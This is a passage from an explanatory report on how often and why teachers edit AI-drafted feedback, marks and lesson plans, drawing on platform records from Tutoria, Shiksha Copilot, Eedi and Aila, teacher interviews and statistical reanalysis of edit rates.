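These are examples that one person picked out, so they show that such edits happen but not how often.

### Differences between teachers

Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their drafts. A quarter edited more than 33%, and the top tenth edited roughly two-thirds. According to the results section, 60 of the 117 teachers edited at least once, which means 57 (48.7%) never did, but the discussion section states that more than half never edited.

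Some of those 57 may have edited nothing because they received too few drafts. A teacher who tends to edit one draft in five and receives only three has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of editing none of them. Others may have accepted dozens without reading any, which Tutoria's records can't show because they don't include reading time. The researchers warn that acceptance "should not be equated with agreement or trust". *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Princeton that did record time, logging how many seconds teaching assistants spent on the feedback step.

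The drafts were also very unevenly spread. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the individual numbers lie from the average, was 39.6. From these two figures it is possible to work out a minimum for the busiest teacher. If n is the number of drafts that each teacher reviewed, then

largest n ≥ Σn² / Σn ≈ 197,000 / 1,349 ≈ 146

So at least one teacher reviewed 146 drafts or more, which is over a tenth of the whole collection.

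When a few teachers receive a large share of the drafts, a pooled edit rate can describe them better than it describes everyone else. If one teacher receives 400 drafts and edits 5% of them, while nine others receive 10 drafts each and edit half, the pooled rate is about 13%.

| | Drafts | Edited | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One busy teacher | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Nine other teachers together | 90 | 45 | 50% |
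| All drafts pooled | 490 | 65 | 13% |
| Average of the ten teachers' rates | | | 45.5% |

A vendor could truthfully report that teachers edit 13% of drafts, even though nine of the ten teachers edit half of theirs. This pooled rate shows what share of comments reach students unedited, but it would mislead a head teacher who wants to know what a typical teacher does with the drafts.

Tutoria's pooled edit rate is 22%, and the average teacher's edit rate may be close to that, since the percentiles put it between 13% and 28%. Few teachers edit at close to either rate, since about half edit almost nothing and a tenth edit most of what they see.

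The uneven spread also makes the results less certain than 1,349 drafts would suggest. Drafts that the same teacher reviewed are not independent, because someone who cuts one long comment will probably cut the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering shrinks the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the 146 from the calculation above and ρ is the correlation between two drafts from the same teacher. If ρ is assumed to be only 0.1, the design effect is 15.5, and the 1,349 drafts provide about as much information as 87 independent ones. The uncertainty range for the 77.8% acceptance rate would then be about 69% to 87%. The researchers' tests on feedback types also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat each message as independent. Their comparison of edited and unedited drafts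 within each teacher is less affected.

### Predicting which drafts teachers will edit

If teachers edited because of something in the text, their edits should be predictable from it. Borchers and colleagues trained three types of prediction model on embeddings of two-thirds of the drafts and tested them on the remaining third. No teacher appeared in both parts, so the models couldn't succeed by learning individual teachers' habits.

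The main measure of the models' performance was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen edited draft as more likely to need editing than a randomly chosen unedited one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The best of the three models, a set of decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, scored 0.75.

The score is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.77. The researchers calculated this interval by redrawing the test group of teachers at random 10,000 times and scoring the model on each new group. The original score is almost at the top of the interval, which suggests that it depended heavily on which teachers were in the test group. The same model scored 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.42. That interval is compatible with a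 model that can hardly predict edits at all.

Even the more favourable score leaves much unexplained. The models had neither the student's answer nor the teacher's tag, and no information about who the teacher was or how busy they were. Nothing in a friendly comment on a correct answer, for example, would help a model predict the plagiarism warning. The researchers list the type of error, the teacher's aim in grading, the customs of the subject and time pressure as likely influences. A model that had each teacher's past edit rate would probably do much better, because teachers differ so much.

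The score may also overstate how much the wording influences edits. A draft that mentions the periodic table comes from the high-school chemistry classes. If chemistry teachers edited less often than the university instructors, a model could predict edits better than chance from the draft's subject, rather than from anything a teacher might object to.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that better predictions could direct teachers to the drafts most likely to need revision. This could save time, but the predictions would also miss the kinds of problems that teachers missed in their past edits, and teachers might assume that an unflagged draft is safe to send.

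### An earlier experiment on the same platform

Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues (*Empowering Instructors with AI*, 2025) tested the platform in a controlled experiment with 65 university instructors. They collected usage data and used the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard framework for studying why people adopt new technology, to ask the instructors how useful and relevant they found the tool. They concluded that the AI feedback helped instructors give more detailed, personalised comments in less time. Borchers and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that teachers often forward AI feedback with little or no change.

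Instructors could produce more detailed comments in less time by sending drafts unedited, so the speed doesn't show that they checked what they sent. The two studies also may not be independent. Several people worked on both, and the later study includes data from a controlled experiment with university instructors that may be the experiment reported in the earlier one.

### Other records of edits and overrides

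Outside Tutoria, the share of AI output that people change varies widely. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) logged what happened to messages that an AI model drafted for online mathematics chats with pupils at five UK secondary schools. Seventeen experienced teachers, working as tutors, reviewed each message before the pupil saw it. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on AI marking at Studitory, an Australian website where high-school students prepare for their final exams. In the *CoGrader* (2025) study, 12 university instructors and teaching assistants graded five project reports with GPT-4o's help.

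| Record | What the model produces | If nobody acts | Share that people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoria | Comments on short answers | The comment waits for the teacher | 22.2% of 1,349 drafts |
| Eedi | Messages in a tutoring chat | The message waits for the tutor | 25.6% of 3,617 drafts |
| Studitory | Marks and feedback on exam practice | The mark stands | 2.91% of 3,166 answers |
| *CoGrader* | Scores and comments on reports | The grader still has to decide the grade | 64.09% of scores and comments on criteria set aside for human judgment |

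Studitory's low override rate probably has a lot to do with its default, which is to mark answers without waiting for a person. An answer that nobody looked at therefore counts the same as one that a tutor checked and approved. The paper doesn't identify who made the 92 overrides, and no one entered a reason for any of them. The total is also a little unclear, because the paper reports 544 marking log entries for the same five weeks without explaining how they relate to the 3,166 answers.

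A mark that no one overrides can still be wrong. The researchers compared the system with a human tutor on an economics question that required students to discuss the consequences of a growing current account deficit. The tutor gave one answer 4 out of 4 and called it a model response. The system gave it 1, because its settings required arguments on both sides whenever a question said "discuss". The paper calls this setting incorrect. If it were active on the website, it would lower the mark of every student who gave a one-sided answer to such a question, and many of them would have no way to know. The tutor's marks are not a perfect standard either. The tutor gave 0 to an answer with very bad spelling, while the system gave it 1 because enough of its meaning was clear. The researchers criticised the tutor for judging the writing instead of the content.

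The participants in *CoGrader* worked under almost opposite conditions. They had 50 minutes for five reports, were paid for their time and knew that researchers were studying how they graded. They also decided which criteria the AI could score alone and which needed their judgment, and the 64% covers only the latter. All 12 said they had reviewed nearly every AI comment. This shows that graders can be very active when they have time and have already decided where to check the AI's work, but it is a poor guide to what the same people would do with a hundred reports at the end of term.

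Eedi's rate is close to Tutoria's, though its tutors were under stricter instructions to revise each message until they would be happy to send it as their own. Reviewers grouped the edits by apparent purpose after another AI model had made a first attempt. The most common purpose was to change the pace of the conversation (44.3%), usually so that a pupil who had the right answer could move on. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. In one example, the model drafted a message asking a pupil with the right answer to explain why it was right, and the tutor gave part of the explanation instead. This made the message more informative, the opposite of the main trend in Tutoria.

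The headline figure from Eedi also shows that the size of an edit can be misleading. The company and Google report that tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with no edits or "minimal" ones, meaning a change of one or two characters. Most of these minimal edits removed or replaced an emoji, but the messages counted as approved also include one in which the model gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3.

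This was one of five factual errors that reviewers found, which the paper gives as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. But the reviewers looked for errors only in the 926 messages that tutors had edited or rewritten. The count would leave out any errors that tutors missed in the 2,691 messages they accepted, so the true number could be higher.

Other records confirm that teachers do much more than shorten AI feedback. *REVA* (2025) classified 107 edits that instructors made to AI feedback on students' computer programs. Of these, 55 changed the level of detail, often by cutting what the instructor thought unnecessary; 41 pointed out problems the draft had missed; and 42 added encouragement. An edit could count in more than one group. Adding a missed problem takes more work than trimming because the instructor first has to find the problem in the student's code, but a similarity score might treat both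 edits alike.

Teachers may also accept some parts of a draft and change or reject others. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) reports that secondary teachers often ignored or adjusted the AI's scores but valued its written comments, partly because the model used different point scales for different students or deducted marks for things the task didn't ask for. However, 42% of the teachers said the feedback wasn't useful. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, university teaching assistants likewise adopted many of the model's comments but reversed an average of 2.83 of its judgments per essay.

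Some newer tools record edits in more detail and show them to the teacher. *AICoFe* (2026) describes a university feedback system that combines text from three language models. Its dashboard shows, for every comment sent, how much text came from each model and how much the teacher changed. Teachers can review their past comments to see whether they favour one model or put more effort into some students' feedback than others'. A teacher who has stopped editing could also notice it there.

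## Platform records of edits to AI-written lesson plans

Teachers on Tutoria changed 22% of the comments that a model drafted for them, while teachers using Shiksha Copilot, the lesson-planning tool in the Indian state of Karnataka, changed only 1.5% of their plans. Records of an earlier round of review, the teachers' own ratings of the plans and interviews with 22 of the teachers suggest explanations for this low rate besides teachers approving of nearly all the plans.

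### Two rounds of review

Shiksha Copilot ran from December 2024 to March 2025, for grades 5 to 10. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is well behind today's best models. Karnataka's education department requires lesson plans in the "5E" format, which takes a class through five phases: Engage, Explore, Explain, Elaborate and Evaluate. The tool gave the model relevant passages from the state's textbooks so that the drafts would follow the syllabus.

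The 23 curators were experienced teachers and student educators, all with a degree in their subject. For each lesson, the model first drafted the learning objectives (what students should be able to do by the end), and a curator corrected them. The model then used the corrected objectives to write the plan in separate blocks, such as an activity or a set of questions. The curator rated each block and revised it where necessary. Finally, a smaller model translated the finished English plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and a Kannada-medium curator checked the translation.

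All 1,043 classroom teachers, from 757 schools, could make their own copies of these plans and edit the text by hand. The organisation that ran the project also gave 146 of the more engaged teachers extra tools, including AI editing and a chatbot linked to each plan.

The researchers compared versions at both stages: the model's draft with the curator's version, and the curator's version with the teacher's copy.

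### What the curators changed

*Shiksha Copilot* reports that curators reviewed 7,744 blocks of the English plans and changed 314 of them (4.1%). Of these edits, 70.7% were to formatting, such as line breaks, bold type and punctuation. The other 29.3% changed the content of about 92 blocks, or about 1.2% of all blocks reviewed. Curators rated 96% of blocks suitable for the classroom as they stood and 0.34% unusable, usually because the text broke off or contained an error message.

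Many content edits repaired multiple-choice questions. The model had written wrong answer options or repeated an option, and curators corrected these and marked the right answer for the teacher. They took extra care with the questions because students would use them directly. Other edits clarified explanations, fixed factual errors or realigned a block with the syllabus.

The 4.1% excludes the curators' most extensive work, on the learning objectives. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model proposed three objectives, covering the concept of reflection, its laws and how light behaves on polished surfaces. The curator replaced them with seven, adding how mirrors form images and how concave and convex mirrors differ. One curator, who had worked on 42 plans, said the objectives definitely needed an expert teacher, while an ordinary teacher could spot the two or three small things wrong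 in the plan itself.

The low edit rate therefore applies to plans the model wrote after a teacher had told it what the lesson should cover. If the model had worked from its own three objectives, the plan might have left out concave mirrors. A curator checking one block at a time could then have found nothing wrong, because the fault would have been a missing block.

The Kannada plans needed far more work.

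| | English plans | Kannada plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the analysis | 965 | 26 |
| Blocks that curators changed | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Changed blocks where only the formatting changed | 70.7% | 2.5% |

The teaching content of the Kannada plans was largely sound, but the translation was too literal. Long sentences came out ungrammatical or nonsensical. The translation model used the word for eyeglasses where the lesson was about mirrors, and a similar but wrong word for multiplication. It also left English words in Kannada sentences. Mathematics had the highest edit rate, at 99.0%, probably because it uses technical terms that are rare in everyday Kannada.

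### Differences between curators

Individual curators changed between 0% and 16.67% of the English blocks they reviewed. The rates for whole subjects varied less, from 0.82% in social science to 6.16% in English. Variance, a measure of spread, was 24.22 between curators, nearly four times the 6.19 between subjects. The researchers conclude that reviewing style influenced the edits more than the subject did.

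The ratio is harder to interpret than it looks. A subject's edit rate is an average over several curators, and averages always vary less than the individual figures behind them. The project had 15 English-medium curators and four main subjects, so roughly four curators worked on each. If the subject made no difference at all, the variance between subjects would be about a quarter of the variance between curators:

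24.22 / 4 ≈ 6.1

This is almost exactly the reported figure. The differences between subjects could therefore come entirely from differences between the curators who reviewed them. The calculation is rough, because there are few subjects and some curators covered more than one, but it supports the researchers' conclusion.

Chance also plays some part, since a curator who reviewed only 12 blocks would reach 16.67% by changing two. But in the researchers' statistical test, the probability that chance alone would produce differences this large was less than one in 1,000. The interviews are consistent with this result, since some curators described themselves as stricter than others. Most edits in mathematics corrected errors in the questions, while those in English were largely a matter of taste. At least one curator gave every block the same rating.

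Only one curator reviewed each plan, so the records can't show which curators were right. Having two curators independently review the same sample of plans would have helped settle this.

An edit rate of 4% therefore partly reflects how much the curators tend to edit. Suppose a company compares two models and sends the first one's plans to a curator who changes 10% of everything and the second one's to a curator who changes 2%. The second model would look five times better even if the drafts were equally good. The company could avoid this by giving both models' drafts to the same people. Even without this precaution, edit rates can reveal large differences in quality. The gap between 4.1% and 94.4% is much wider than the range between individual curators, and the Kannada edits fixed errors that any fluent reader could identify.

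### What the teachers changed

Teachers made 5,542 copies of the curated plans and changed 85 of them (1.53%). For the Kannada plans, they changed 19 of 1,480 copies (1.28%). The difference between teachers and curators is larger than it seems, because the curators' rate counts blocks and the teachers' rate counts whole plans. If each of the 314 blocks that curators edited belonged to a different plan, the curators edited about a third of the English plans.

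The curators' work had left teachers less to correct, most clearly in Kannada. Curators had changed almost every block of the Kannada plans, and teachers then left nearly 99% of the plans alone. Someone who had only the teachers' records might wrongly conclude that the AI wrote excellent Kannada.

If a curator missed an error, it could spread widely. There were 1,480 Kannada copies, an average of about 57 for each of the 26 plans in the analysis. A teacher who noticed the error could correct it only in their own copy. Many teachers told the researchers they would like a way to share the activities they had tried in class.

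Teachers' ratings are the clearest sign on the platform that they did not approve of every plan they left unedited. They rated about 85% of plans "very good", 13% as needing some improvement and 2% as not meeting requirements. If these ratings cover all the plans, teachers were dissatisfied with about 830 of them. Even if all 85 edited plans were among these, teachers edited only about one in ten of the plans they thought needed work. They rated 18% of the Kannada plans as needing improvement, compared with 11% of the English ones, but edited the Kannada plans no more often.

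The effort of editing probably explains part of this. Nearly nine in ten teachers (87.6%) used the tool on a smartphone, where rewriting a long, structured plan is tedious. Most teachers also had to make any changes by hand. The 146 teachers with AI editing could show whether easier editing leads to more edits, but only roughly, because the organisation had chosen them for their enthusiasm.

### Changes that never reached the platform

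In the interviews, teachers said they adapted the plans mostly in their heads. Experienced teachers especially relied on what they already knew and treated the plan as one resource among several. They added ideas from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups, and chose the activities that suited their class from the many in a plan. They seldom had time to record any of this in the tool.

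Some changes made up for what the plans lacked. The plans had no pictures, which made topics such as photosynthesis and parallelograms hard to teach, so teachers searched for images online and showed them to the class on their phones. A grade 6 mathematics teacher found that even the beginner material assumed number skills her students were still learning. Another mathematics teacher would "trust AI for geographical relevance, but not to deliver effective lessons", because it did not know the students' backgrounds.

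The edit rate doesn't include other changes teachers made on the platform. Teachers used the lesson chatbot 111 times and a general chatbot 82 times, mostly to get test questions and classroom activities. They sent only two or three messages each time on average, similar to the teachers in the Turkish trial who did just enough to get a lesson out of the tool. In the project's last month, they also generated 211 question papers with a separate feature. A plan counts as edited if a teacher moves a comma in it, but not if the teacher takes ten new questions from the chatbot, which changes the lesson more.

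The paper states that the low edit rate does not indicate "passive acceptance or blind trust". The interviews are good evidence that some teachers who edited nothing had still thought about what to use. They are much weaker evidence of how common this was, because the researchers interviewed only about 2% of the teachers and relied on what they said instead of watching lessons. All the interviewees had taught for at least seven years. The paper reports that newer teachers follow written plans more closely, so the interviews may have missed the teachers most likely to use a plan exactly as written. One experienced teacher joked that she might "stop thinking about the topics" because the AI supplied information so easily.

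### Plans made for paperwork

Every teacher in the study had to submit written lesson plans to the authorities. Before Shiksha Copilot, a plan typically took 45 to 90 minutes to write, and many teachers wrote theirs by hand because they had no computer. With the tool, most finished in under 15 minutes. An English teacher with 18 years' experience said that teachers submit the same plans every year just for the records. One lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods to teach, but the submitted plan is a single page, so editing it would do little for the students.

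Some officials accepted printouts, while others still required handwriting because they believed that copying out a plan makes a teacher engage with it. Teachers who had to write by hand used the AI's plan as a reference, and the platform would have no record of any cuts or changes they made as they wrote.

The printed plans carried the teacher's name. Teachers liked this because it showed officials that they had created the plans. A teacher's name on a plan is therefore weak evidence that the teacher reviewed the AI-written material.

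However, many plans served both purposes. A teacher could file a plan that no one would read and still use an idea from it in a lesson. In a survey at the end of the project, teachers reported using an average of about six of the tool's activities in class.

Teachers also tended to make their plans in bulk, and 622 users (60.8%) made all of theirs in a single day. Many preferred to plan the whole ten-week term at once because they had no time on ordinary school days. A teacher planning that far ahead can't yet know where the class will struggle, so has less reason to edit. Some of the 622 may only have been trying out the tool during their training.

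But bulk planning explains less of the low edit rate than one might expect from the 60.8% figure. Teachers who used the tool on only one day made an average of 2.62 plans each, while the 401 who used it on several days made an average of 9.8.

| | Users | Plans per user | Plans in total, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-day users | 622 | 2.62 | 1,630 |
| Multi-day users | 401 | 9.8 | 3,930 |

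So the single-day users made fewer than a third of the plans. Even if the single-day users edited none of theirs, the multi-day users edited at most 85 of about 3,930 plans, or 2.2%. Teachers who returned to the tool therefore still left almost every plan unchanged.

### The trust survey

The researchers also asked teachers how much they trusted AI before the training and again three months after the tool's introduction. Among the 406 who answered both times, average trust went from 5.41 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

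Teachers with high trust in AI might file its plans unread or adapt them in class, so high trust doesn't explain the low edit rate. The questions were also about educational AI in general. One was whether teachers trusted AI recommendations as much as a fellow teacher's, and another was whether AI tools would require major changes to their teaching, which isn't really about trust. None was about whether they trusted a plan enough to teach from it without checking.

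Comparing teachers who edited plans with those who didn't would be more useful. The data would allow this, because the researchers linked survey answers to platform accounts through phone numbers. But with only 85 edited plans, the group of editors would be small. The survey also lost about a third of the 601 teachers who completed the first round, and those who disliked the tool may have been more likely to drop out.

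### Records from other lesson-planning tools

Aila is a free lesson assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of teaching resources in the UK. Its design makes an edit rate harder to define than Shiksha Copilot's does. According to Oak's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, the teacher builds a plan section by section, approving each one before moving on. They can request changes in the chat or press a button such as "make this harder". A teacher who asks for a harder quiz halfway through may have no reason to change the finished plan. Comparing the finished plan with the version the teacher downloaded would then show no edits, even though the teacher had asked for a change.

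Oak logs the changes that teachers make inside Aila. Teachers can also fully edit the slides, quizzes and worksheets after downloading them, but Oak can't log those changes. Some later editing is likely, because Aila's lessons contain no images and Oak National Academy's *AI experiments* suggests that teachers add their own after download.

Oak's published figures cover use and satisfaction. Benton (2025), who works for Oak, reported in *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?* that more than 10,000 people started almost 25,000 lesson plans in the first two months, and that 85% of users rated the structure and content of a completed plan fairly high or very high. The figures don't show how many of the plans teachers finished, changed or taught.

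Independent evidence comes from a trial with 464 primary teachers in England. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* describes how teachers refined their plans "either with Aila or offline". The evaluators measured use through weekly diaries, along with interviews and school visits, so they could learn about changes made outside the tool if teachers mentioned them. Many teachers did adapt the output before it was ready for class, according to the foundation's project summary, *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?*

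The trial also shows that a record of edits can miss most lessons, because teachers never ask for a draft. In the group with access to Aila, 81% used it at least once, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and less as the ten weeks went on. Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which many teachers seldom need to do, so low use does not necessarily mean that they disliked the drafts. In Hills and Henkel (2026), *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, Oak's chief executive John Roberts says that this kind of planning takes teachers new to the profession especially long. An edit rate from Aila would therefore describe the unusual lessons for which teachers wanted a new plan, and would probably overrepresent newer teachers.

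The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which ran the evaluation, also arranged to receive data from the platform. Its *School and Teacher privacy notice* (2025) lists the lessons teachers started or downloaded, the refinements they made and the time they spent on each interaction, but not any changes they made after download. Oak was to remove names and send the data lesson by lesson, without identifying individual teachers. Unless the data included an anonymous code for each teacher, nobody could use it to compare teachers as the Karnataka researchers compared curators.

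*How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025) analysed conversations on Colleague AI, another platform for teachers, and found that 63.8% of teachers' requests concerned planning. These records can include a request to shorten an activity, but they don't show whether the activity was still in the plan when the teacher taught the lesson.

| Record | Changes inside the tool | Changes after export |
|---|---|---|
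| *Shiksha Copilot* | Yes, from a comparison of versions | Only what teachers described in interviews |
| Aila's platform data | Yes, as logged refinements | No |
| Diaries, interviews and visits in the Aila trial | Only what teachers reported or showed | Only what teachers reported or showed |
| Colleague AI conversations | Only changes that teachers asked for in the chat | No |

The Colleague AI conversations show how much of a draft comes from the model's choices. Alignment with learning standards came up in 34.2% of teachers' requests, but in 61.9% of conversations when the researchers also counted the model's responses. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026), a report on the same platform with data from 2,891 active teachers, likewise found that the AI's responses consistently added teaching topics to the conversation. A teacher who asks for an activity on fractions may also get a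 list of standards and a closing quiz. If the quiz is still in the saved plan, the teacher may have wanted it or may have planned to skip it.

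## Interviews and surveys on why teachers rework AI output or leave it

Asking teachers is the simplest way to find out why they change AI output or leave it alone, such as why a saved lesson plan still contains a quiz they never asked for. In interviews, teachers have described much more reworking than platforms record. In Karnataka, for example, teachers edited 1.5% of their plans on the platform but told interviewers that they adapted the plans in their heads. However, teachers who volunteer for an interview may take more care than most, and few will want to admit that they don't check the AI's output.

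### Repair work in Sweden and Australia

In *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025) interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia. They found that the teachers did a great deal of repair work, which is the work of making AI output usable in their own classrooms. The teachers reviewed and repaired what the AI wrote, and sometimes redid it completely. All of them had used AI for tasks such as planning lessons, making resources, marking and writing feedback, according to Duggan in *Teachers spend 'ironic' amount of time re-working AI material*.

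Some teachers played this work down as "tweaking" or "fiddling around". Others spoke of "negotiating", or of "going back to using myself only". Tweaking may mean changing a few words, but a teacher who goes back to working alone has discarded the draft. Interviews are a poor way to find out how common each practice was, because people use such words loosely.

One of the clearest examples comes from a Legal Studies teacher in Victoria, Australia. Exam questions there use a small set of instruction words, such as "discuss", "evaluate" and "analyse", but the AI kept adding others. Victoria also defines the principles of justice in its own way and leaves out rights, which many other countries include. A question that ignored these rules might be good elsewhere, but it would not prepare students for the Victorian exam. The teacher had tried and failed to teach the tool the local syllabus.

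Teachers also disliked the style. One said the output was so stilted that it sounded like spam. Prompting again often made it worse, with each new version flatter and more generic than the last. At that point it made sense for teachers to write the material themselves.

Selwyn and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the tools, not in teachers' lack of prompting skill. Mishra (2025) notes in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* that all the interviewees had used generative AI and felt confident with it, which gives the argument some support. But confident teachers may still prompt poorly, and interviews can't show what a better prompt would have produced. The researchers concede that longer prompting might solve some of the problems, though it would also take up the time that AI is supposed to save. Newer models have probably solved others. A teacher can now give a model the whole Victorian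 syllabus, and it would be easy to test whether this improves the exam questions.

### What the model doesn't know about a class

One teacher in the study, quoted by Mishra, complained that AI "doesn't know my students", or the school, its values or its rules, so it writes general lesson plans that need a lot of changes. According to Duggan, much of the repair work involved guessing how a particular class or small group would respond to the material. Teachers checked facts, but they also relied on what had worked before and what felt right.

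Teachers could put some of this knowledge into a prompt, such as the words a class has learned or the school's rules, although this takes time and privacy may limit what they can share about individual students. Other facts come to mind only when the teacher reads the draft. For instance, a teacher who asked for ten questions on percentages might see a word problem about a family holiday and remember that one student's parents have just separated.

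In *Fixing teachers' problems?*, Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn (2026) draw on interviews with Swedish teachers to argue that parts of teaching rest on tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but can't fully explain, and that this knowledge can't be reduced to training data. Their approach comes from maintenance and repair studies, which examines the often unnoticed labour that keeps technologies working.

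The interviews better support the weaker claim that teachers can't write everything relevant into a prompt in advance. A system might still learn some of it without an explanation, for example from a year of one teacher's edits. The paper also isn't fully independent support for the earlier paper, because the same three researchers wrote both and the Swedish interviews may overlap.

Teachers' repairs can also make an AI tool look better than it is. Mishra says the researchers compare this to self-checkout machines, which seem to work by themselves partly because people step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, a head teacher who sees a good worksheet may credit the AI with the teacher's work. Mishra worries that new teachers may not recognise what needs repair.

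### Trainee teachers who found the feedback too long

Fredriksson (2025), in *GIFT-AI*, describes a class activity for trainee English teachers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Each trainee wrote feedback on a learner's text, then asked ChatGPT for feedback on the same text, trying several prompts and comparing the results with their own comments. This order is useful because the trainees formed their own judgment before they saw ChatGPT's feedback, which teachers on a drafting platform rarely do.

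Most of the trainees were hesitant about using AI for feedback. One was scared that the AI feedback was "too much", and another would have been more selective about what to comment on. Others found it too general, less personal than their own, or wrong in places. A few were positive and thought it could save them time. Of the 22 who answered a questionnaire, 17 had never used generative AI for feedback on a text, so many of these opinions are first impressions.

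The activity didn't require the trainees to edit the AI's feedback or send it to a learner, so it shows that some of them wanted to select from the feedback, but not which comments they would have kept. Few if any had a clear idea of how they would use AI for feedback in a classroom.

The trainees' complaints may also have as much to do with inexperience as with the AI. They worried about seeming mean, frustrating learners and giving feedback that was too strict or detailed. Fredriksson notes that trainees are often cautious about correcting errors. An experienced teacher might think the learner needs to hear most of the same long list of comments. The shortened text doesn't show whether a teacher cut a comment out of sound judgment about what the learner can absorb or to avoid saying something unwelcome.

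One trainee remarked that anyone who has to check all the AI feedback could just as well write their own. Besides reading a draft or sending it unread, a teacher can write the comment without AI. A careful teacher has no reason to ask for a draft if checking and repairing it takes longer than writing a comment from scratch.

### Seven teachers who personalised mathematics problems

Interviews usually rely on teachers' memories of what they changed and why. For *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead recorded seven US mathematics teachers as they used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to rewrite problems from their curriculum. The teachers explained what they were doing as they worked, with two researchers present. Their 521 seventh-grade students then received the rewritten problems.

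The teachers wrote 143 problems with 558 prompts, 415 of which were follow-ups to the first request. The researchers sorted the follow-ups by purpose. The table lists the main categories, and one prompt can count in several.

| What the teacher wanted | Follow-up prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A specific reference that the teacher chose | 105 | Name the video game Mario Kart |
| A specific reference that ChatGPT chose | 99 | Replace "bags of chips" with a brand |
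| Realistic numbers or quantities | 92 | Nobody can have half a coin |
| A realistic situation | 64 | Use snacks that a concession stand would sell |
| Background information | 45 | Which daytime outdoor events do teenagers go to? |
| A better fit with students' age | 37 | Use a brand that is popular in middle school |
| A local connection | 30 | Make it about a college player from Texas |
| Easier reading | 27 | Make it less wordy |
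| Different mathematics | 16 | Use decimals, as in the original |
| Removal of inappropriate or biased content | 9 | Choose an influencer without "PR issues" |

Only 16 of the 415 follow-ups were about the difficulty or clarity of the mathematics. Most were about whether a problem would seem real or familiar to the students. This fits what the Swedish and Australian teachers said about their repair work, and it is stronger evidence because it comes from what teachers did. The task explains part of the pattern, though, because the teachers had set out to add popular references and started from published problems whose mathematics was already sound. Someone writing new problems from scratch would probably have to correct more of the mathematics.

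Teachers used a few prompts to fix more serious faults. In one case, ChatGPT had turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, and the teacher had to ask for a driver who obeyed the speed limit. Another problem tracked a person's weight, which the teacher considered unsuitable for the students. Such changes were rare, but they may matter more to students than a change of snack brand.

The students paid more attention to the games, foods and apps mentioned in the problems than to whether the problems were realistic. When the researchers asked whether anything in a problem was inaccurate, 13 of the 446 answers identified something wrong with the situation and 5 identified something wrong with the numbers. Students more often wrote about whether they liked the game, food or app. They rated the problems an average of 2.46 out of 5 for interest. The study had no comparison group, so it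 is unclear whether they would have found the original problems even less interesting.

Ratings were highest for problems that took about three to five prompts, although the differences were small. Teachers may have needed more prompts for difficult problems, which students would have liked less anyway. That could explain the lower ratings after many prompts, but not after very few. Walkington and colleagues suggest that a few follow-ups let teachers fix weaknesses, while a long exchange was a sign that the problem didn't suit the topic.

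Each version of a problem took about four minutes to write. The researchers had hoped that teachers would write four versions of every problem, each for a different interest, but soon saw that this was unrealistic, because a set of ten problems would have taken 160 minutes. The teachers wrote one or two versions instead, so a student who disliked the topics offered still had to work on one of them. The teachers knew that their students' interests were more varied than this, but didn't have time to write for all of them.

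In a related paper, Walkington, Beauchamp and Pruitt-Britton report that teachers thought personalising problems with AI fitted reasonably well into their work, but were concerned about the time it took and how realistic the problems were.

### Minecraft for a lesson on circles

Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (2026) describes a case from this research in which a teacher asked AI for help livening up a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, and it suggested Minecraft. The game is popular with students, but the suggestion needed reframing because Minecraft's world is made of blocks and has no true circles. Education Week (2026) also reports that AI often struggles to write questions that match how people use mathematics outside school.

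The main text of the journal article doesn't include this case. A teacher's simplest repair would be to keep circles and replace the game, perhaps with a bicycle wheel. Students could measure the wheel's diameter and work out how far the bicycle travels in one rotation.

A more ambitious teacher could keep the game and change what students do with it. Players can build rough circles out of blocks, so students could make a flat disc with a radius of 10 blocks. The formula πr² gives an area of about 314. If students include every block whose centre is within 10 block-widths of the central block's centre, they will need 317. They could then discuss why the numbers differ, which would turn the unsuitable suggestion into a lesson on approximation.

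The teacher could also keep Minecraft and switch to fractions, which Aniefuna says suit the game well. This would not be reframing, because the class would lose its lesson on circles.

A teacher needs to know something about both geometry and Minecraft to see the problem. A teacher who has never played the game might accept the suggestion because students like it. The teachers in the study sometimes asked ChatGPT what students like, including whether young people still eat Takis, a brand of spicy snack. If the model is wrong, asking it again may not reveal the mistake. Walkington and colleagues suggest that teachers may examine AI output less critically when they think the AI knows more about students' interests than they do.

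### Drafts that teachers were happy to use

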